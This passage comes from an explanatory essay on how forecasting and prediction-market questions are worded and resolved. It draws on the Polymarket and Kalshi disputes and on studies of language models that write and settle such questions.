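| Eastern Standard Time | A yes for rain at 9 p.m. on December 31, when it is already January 1 in London | What to do if the station's daily totals follow another clock |
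| No snow | A yes for melted snow in the gauge | How to divide a single total for mixed rain and snow |
| Missing data | A no because nobody published a figure | What to do if a broken gauge reports zero |

The choice of weather station can easily change the answer. According to *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026), Kalshi's market on the highest temperature in New York uses a station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two often record different temperatures. A rule can also give an exact time but no source. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi market for predicting which AI model would be "top-ranked" at 10:00 a.m. on April 30, 2026. The rule didn't name a ranking, so Kalshi had to pick one.

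The criteria also change the subject of the question from rain in Montreal to what a single gauge at the airport records. If it pours downtown while the airport stays dry, the answer is no. That hardly matters in a forecasting contest, but it matters to someone planning an outdoor event downtown.

### How Metaculus writes and settles questions

Metaculus' *Question Template* has separate fields for background, resolution criteria, primary and secondary sources, and fine print, and an optional log of who changed the question and when. Metaculus tells writers to make the title match the conditions and to put tedious details in the fine print. Its *Question Approval Checklist* includes checking whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. By that standard, the headline of the Montreal question should probably mention the airport.

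Some questions still have no good answer on their resolution date. Metaculus resolves them as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and as "annulled" when the question was faulty or one of its assumptions failed. A platform that only keeps score can easily leave these questions out of everyone's results. This is harder on a market, where people have money at stake and annulling a question takes a win away from someone.

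Forecasters disagree about what a judge should do when the criteria are unclear. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* proposes that the judge follow the intent behind the question, and a participant in the discussion says Metaculus is much closer to applying strict rules. Strict rules are more predictable, but they can produce an answer that nobody wanted. Judging by intent avoids some of those answers if the writer's intent is on record.

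### A suit, a bitcoin sale and a death

On Polymarket, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, which is money they may lose if they are wrong. If nobody challenges the proposal in time, it becomes final. Repeated challenges lead to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, where those who have staked more UMA get more votes.

In 2025, Polymarket asked, "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) recounts that Zelenskyy then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it was not a matching set or that he wore no tie. The Defiant's *Polymarket caught in crossfire over Zelenskyy suit bet* reported that the BBC and Reuters had called the outfit a suit, but that UMA voters had decided in May that a similar one was not a suit.

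Traders proposed and challenged both answers. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, more than 92% of the voting power in each of three votes went against calling the outfit a suit. The market closed on July 8 with the answer no, after $242 million of trading. More than 57% of that came in the last six days, when the market should already have been settled, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Even a clairvoyant who knew every detail of the outfit would have had to ask what "suit" meant. Another sentence saying whether the jacket and trousers had to match would probably have prevented most of the trouble.

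In 2026, Polymarket users traded on whether Strategy, a company that holds more than 800,000 bitcoins, would sell any of them by May 31. This account comes from Galaxy (2026), a financial firm that held Yes shares. The rules named information from the company and the blockchain as the main source. On June 1, Strategy announced that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31, and the price of a Yes share rose from about 10 cents to 80. At 1 p.m. that day, Polymarket added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Within seconds, the price fell below 1 cent.

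In Polymarket's market on a Strategy bitcoin sale, someone proposed resolving the question to "no", and someone else challenged the proposal with a bond of about $750. After this happened a second time, the market went to a vote, and about 98.6% of the voting power supported "no", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The market had a trading volume of $301 million, and one trader said he had lost $500,000. The same sale led the markets with later deadlines in the series to resolve to "yes" without a dispute.

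Galaxy calls the note a retroactive rule change. The firm had money on the other side, but its reading of the rules seems right. Under the rules, the question was whether Strategy would sell by the deadline, and nobody had to know about the sale by then. The question passes the clairvoyance test, since a clairvoyant would have known about the sale. The problem was the phrase "by May 31", which the judges applied to the date of the confirmation instead of the date of the sale. A database would store the two dates in separate columns, so anyone writing a SQL query would have to choose one.

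The prices on June 1 also show that when a human judge decides the outcome, a forecast can measure expectations about the ruling rather than the event. Traders knew about the sale before the note appeared, so a price of 80 cents could only reflect how likely they thought the judges were to count it. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a similar problem in a market about Iran. Traders agreed that an American rescue operation did not meet the criteria and pushed the price close to zero, but the final ruling was that it did.

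Kalshi had a market on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's Supreme Leader before March 1, 2026. American and Israeli strikes killed him on February 28. Many holders of Yes shares expected a full payout, but Kalshi settled the market under a "death carve-out", a special rule for deaths (Chepkova, 2026, *'Khamenei Out' Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi*). The market had attracted more than $50 million in trading. Customers then filed a class action over $54 million in unpaid winnings, according to CP24's *Kalshi sued over ouster of Iran leader prediction market* (2026).

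The phrase "out as Supreme Leader" caused the problem here, because in ordinary English it surely covers a leader who has died. Unlike the suit market, this one had a rule for that case, but the rule contradicted the headline. Applying Metaculus's checklist would have exposed the mismatch. The checklist also includes advice to avoid questions that predict a particular person's death.

### How often questions go wrong

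Such disputes are rare. Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, examined 802,863 Polymarket markets that had closed with a result. Of the 529,408 whose history shows whether anyone challenged the answer, 1,634 (0.31%) were disputed. Across all the markets, 0.4% ended in something other than a clear yes or no, such as an even split.

These rates understate how hard question writing is. Most of the markets date from 2026, when Polymarket was adding many routine ones, such as whether the price of a cryptocurrency would rise in the next 15 minutes. The disputed markets accounted for 8.6% of the money traded in the group, about 28 times their share of the markets, possibly because people argue more when more money is at stake. Some badly worded questions also never cause a dispute because the outcome happens to be clear. Metaculus, whose questions are more varied,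 has annulled about 8% of them.

Clarifications are rare too. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,549 on 185,550 Polymarket questions, or about one for every 120. In 83% of the cases where the timing was clear, the clarification came before anyone had proposed an answer. Such clarifications can still come after the relevant news is public. Polymarket's note about Strategy came before the first proposal, but the sale was already public.

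Mahrous compared disputed markets with similar undisputed ones and found that each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. The odds were about five times as high for markets without an identifiable source as for markets that used an automatic data feed. These correlations may not be causal, because a messy subject may lead to both difficult wording and disputes.

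Predicting which questions will lead to a dispute is much harder. Wen and colleagues asked four language models to do this from the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had been disputed. The models were right 40% to 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Mahrous's statistical model did better, ranking a disputed market above an undisputed one 78% of the time. But disputes are so rare that nearly all the markets it flagged would be false alarms. It could still help a platform choose which drafts to review again.

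### Questions that language models write and settle

Careful criteria take time to write, and someone has to look up the answer afterwards. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave both jobs to language models:

1. An agent reads a news article or company report, searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions.
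2. A second agent adds exact criteria to each question.
3. Other agents rate the question's quality, its ambiguity and whether an agent could find the answer. Only questions with top marks on all three continue.
4. A program removes duplicates.
5. After the deadline, three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro look up the answer. If they disagree, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acts as a tiebreaker.

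The system started with 2,500 texts, wrote 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. An expert forecaster resolved 100 of these by hand and found that three needed to be annulled. For two, the source named in the criteria did not publish the necessary figure. For the third, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. The automatic answers were wrong for four of the 100 questions, including two that the system should have annulled.

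From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions need to be annulled and that the system settles about 5% wrongly. They compare their annulment rate favourably with Metaculus's 8%, but the uncertainty range for their estimate is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the machine-written questions may be no better. Those questions also all ended within about three months, which left less time for an unexpected event to make the criteria useless.

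The time savings are clear, though. Even with help from AI, the expert took an average of 13 minutes per question and would have needed about 325 hours to settle all 1,499.

Several of the system's problems involved missing information. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five names linked to Venezuela to its sanctions lists. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated finding nothing in a web search as evidence that nothing had happened. This is the closed-world assumption again, applied to Google results instead of a hospital's records. Gemini also tended to use a search result without checking whether the criteria allowed that source.

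In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested three weaker models on 1,189 Kalshi questions. A vote weighted by their confidence was right 83% of the time. Letting the models debate first reduced this to about 76%, because some gave up correct answers after debating confident models. On 47% of the questions, all three agreed and were confident, and they were right 98% of the time. That implies about 71% accuracy on the rest, which Kota would send to people.

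Wen and colleagues asked five language models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket markets using only information from before the voters' final ruling, and the models agreed with the ruling in 71% to 90% of cases. But agreement with the voters is a doubtful measure of accuracy. In the Strategy market, a model that followed the original rules would have answered yes and been marked wrong.

### Criteria or a formal query?

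Written criteria can cover almost anything people can describe. In January 2026, Polymarket had to decide whether an American raid that captured Venezuela's president was an invasion. Traders had bet more than $10.5 million on whether there would be one. Quartz reports that Polymarket said the market required a "military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". English can state this condition easily, but someone then has to judge the intention, and it would be hard to find a database that records what an army intends.

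Criteria are also readable. The doctor who wants to know about Carla could check a paragraph about nights in hospital much more easily than a probabilistic program. But she would have to read all of it, and the Khamenei market suggests that many people rely on the headline.

Formal queries also depend on human judgement, but it comes earlier, when someone records the data. The clerk who enters Ben's seizure usually doesn't know which queries will use the record, whereas the judge of a forecasting question decides after the event, knowing who will gain. Galaxy cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome in about one in five Polymarket disputes. Hospitals could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing a judge with nothing to gain.

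Time is a bigger obstacle for the drug-safety officer. If she wanted to know which of 3,000 patients had a serious reaction, and a person needed 13 minutes to settle each case, the work would take 650 hours. She could reuse the same criteria for every patient, but a person or a language model would still have to apply them 3,000 times. Once the records are in place, a single SQL query can check all the patients.

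Galaxy wants markets to settle automatically wherever a filing, a price feed or a blockchain record can supply the answer. In effect, those markets would use a formal query for the part of a question a program can check. That would remove many arguments about wording, but an exact rule can still be a bad stand-in for what people care about. Mahrous cites research that found traders manipulating the settlement of Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin markets, but found no such manipulation in the fifteen-minute version.

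Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists several ways criteria can miss the uncertainty the writer had in mind, including "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways". Suppose the criteria for Carla count any night in hospital as serious harm. If she goes in for a planned knee operation, the question resolves yes even though the drug did nothing to her. The doctor can add a clause excluding planned operations, but only if she thinks of that case in advance.

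With a system like the Scientist AI, she could ask for the probability that drug A seriously harms Carla and the probability that the written criteria are met. If the answers were 0.05 and 0.20, she would know that her criteria could be met without serious harm from the drug, and she could look for the missing clause before relying on either number.
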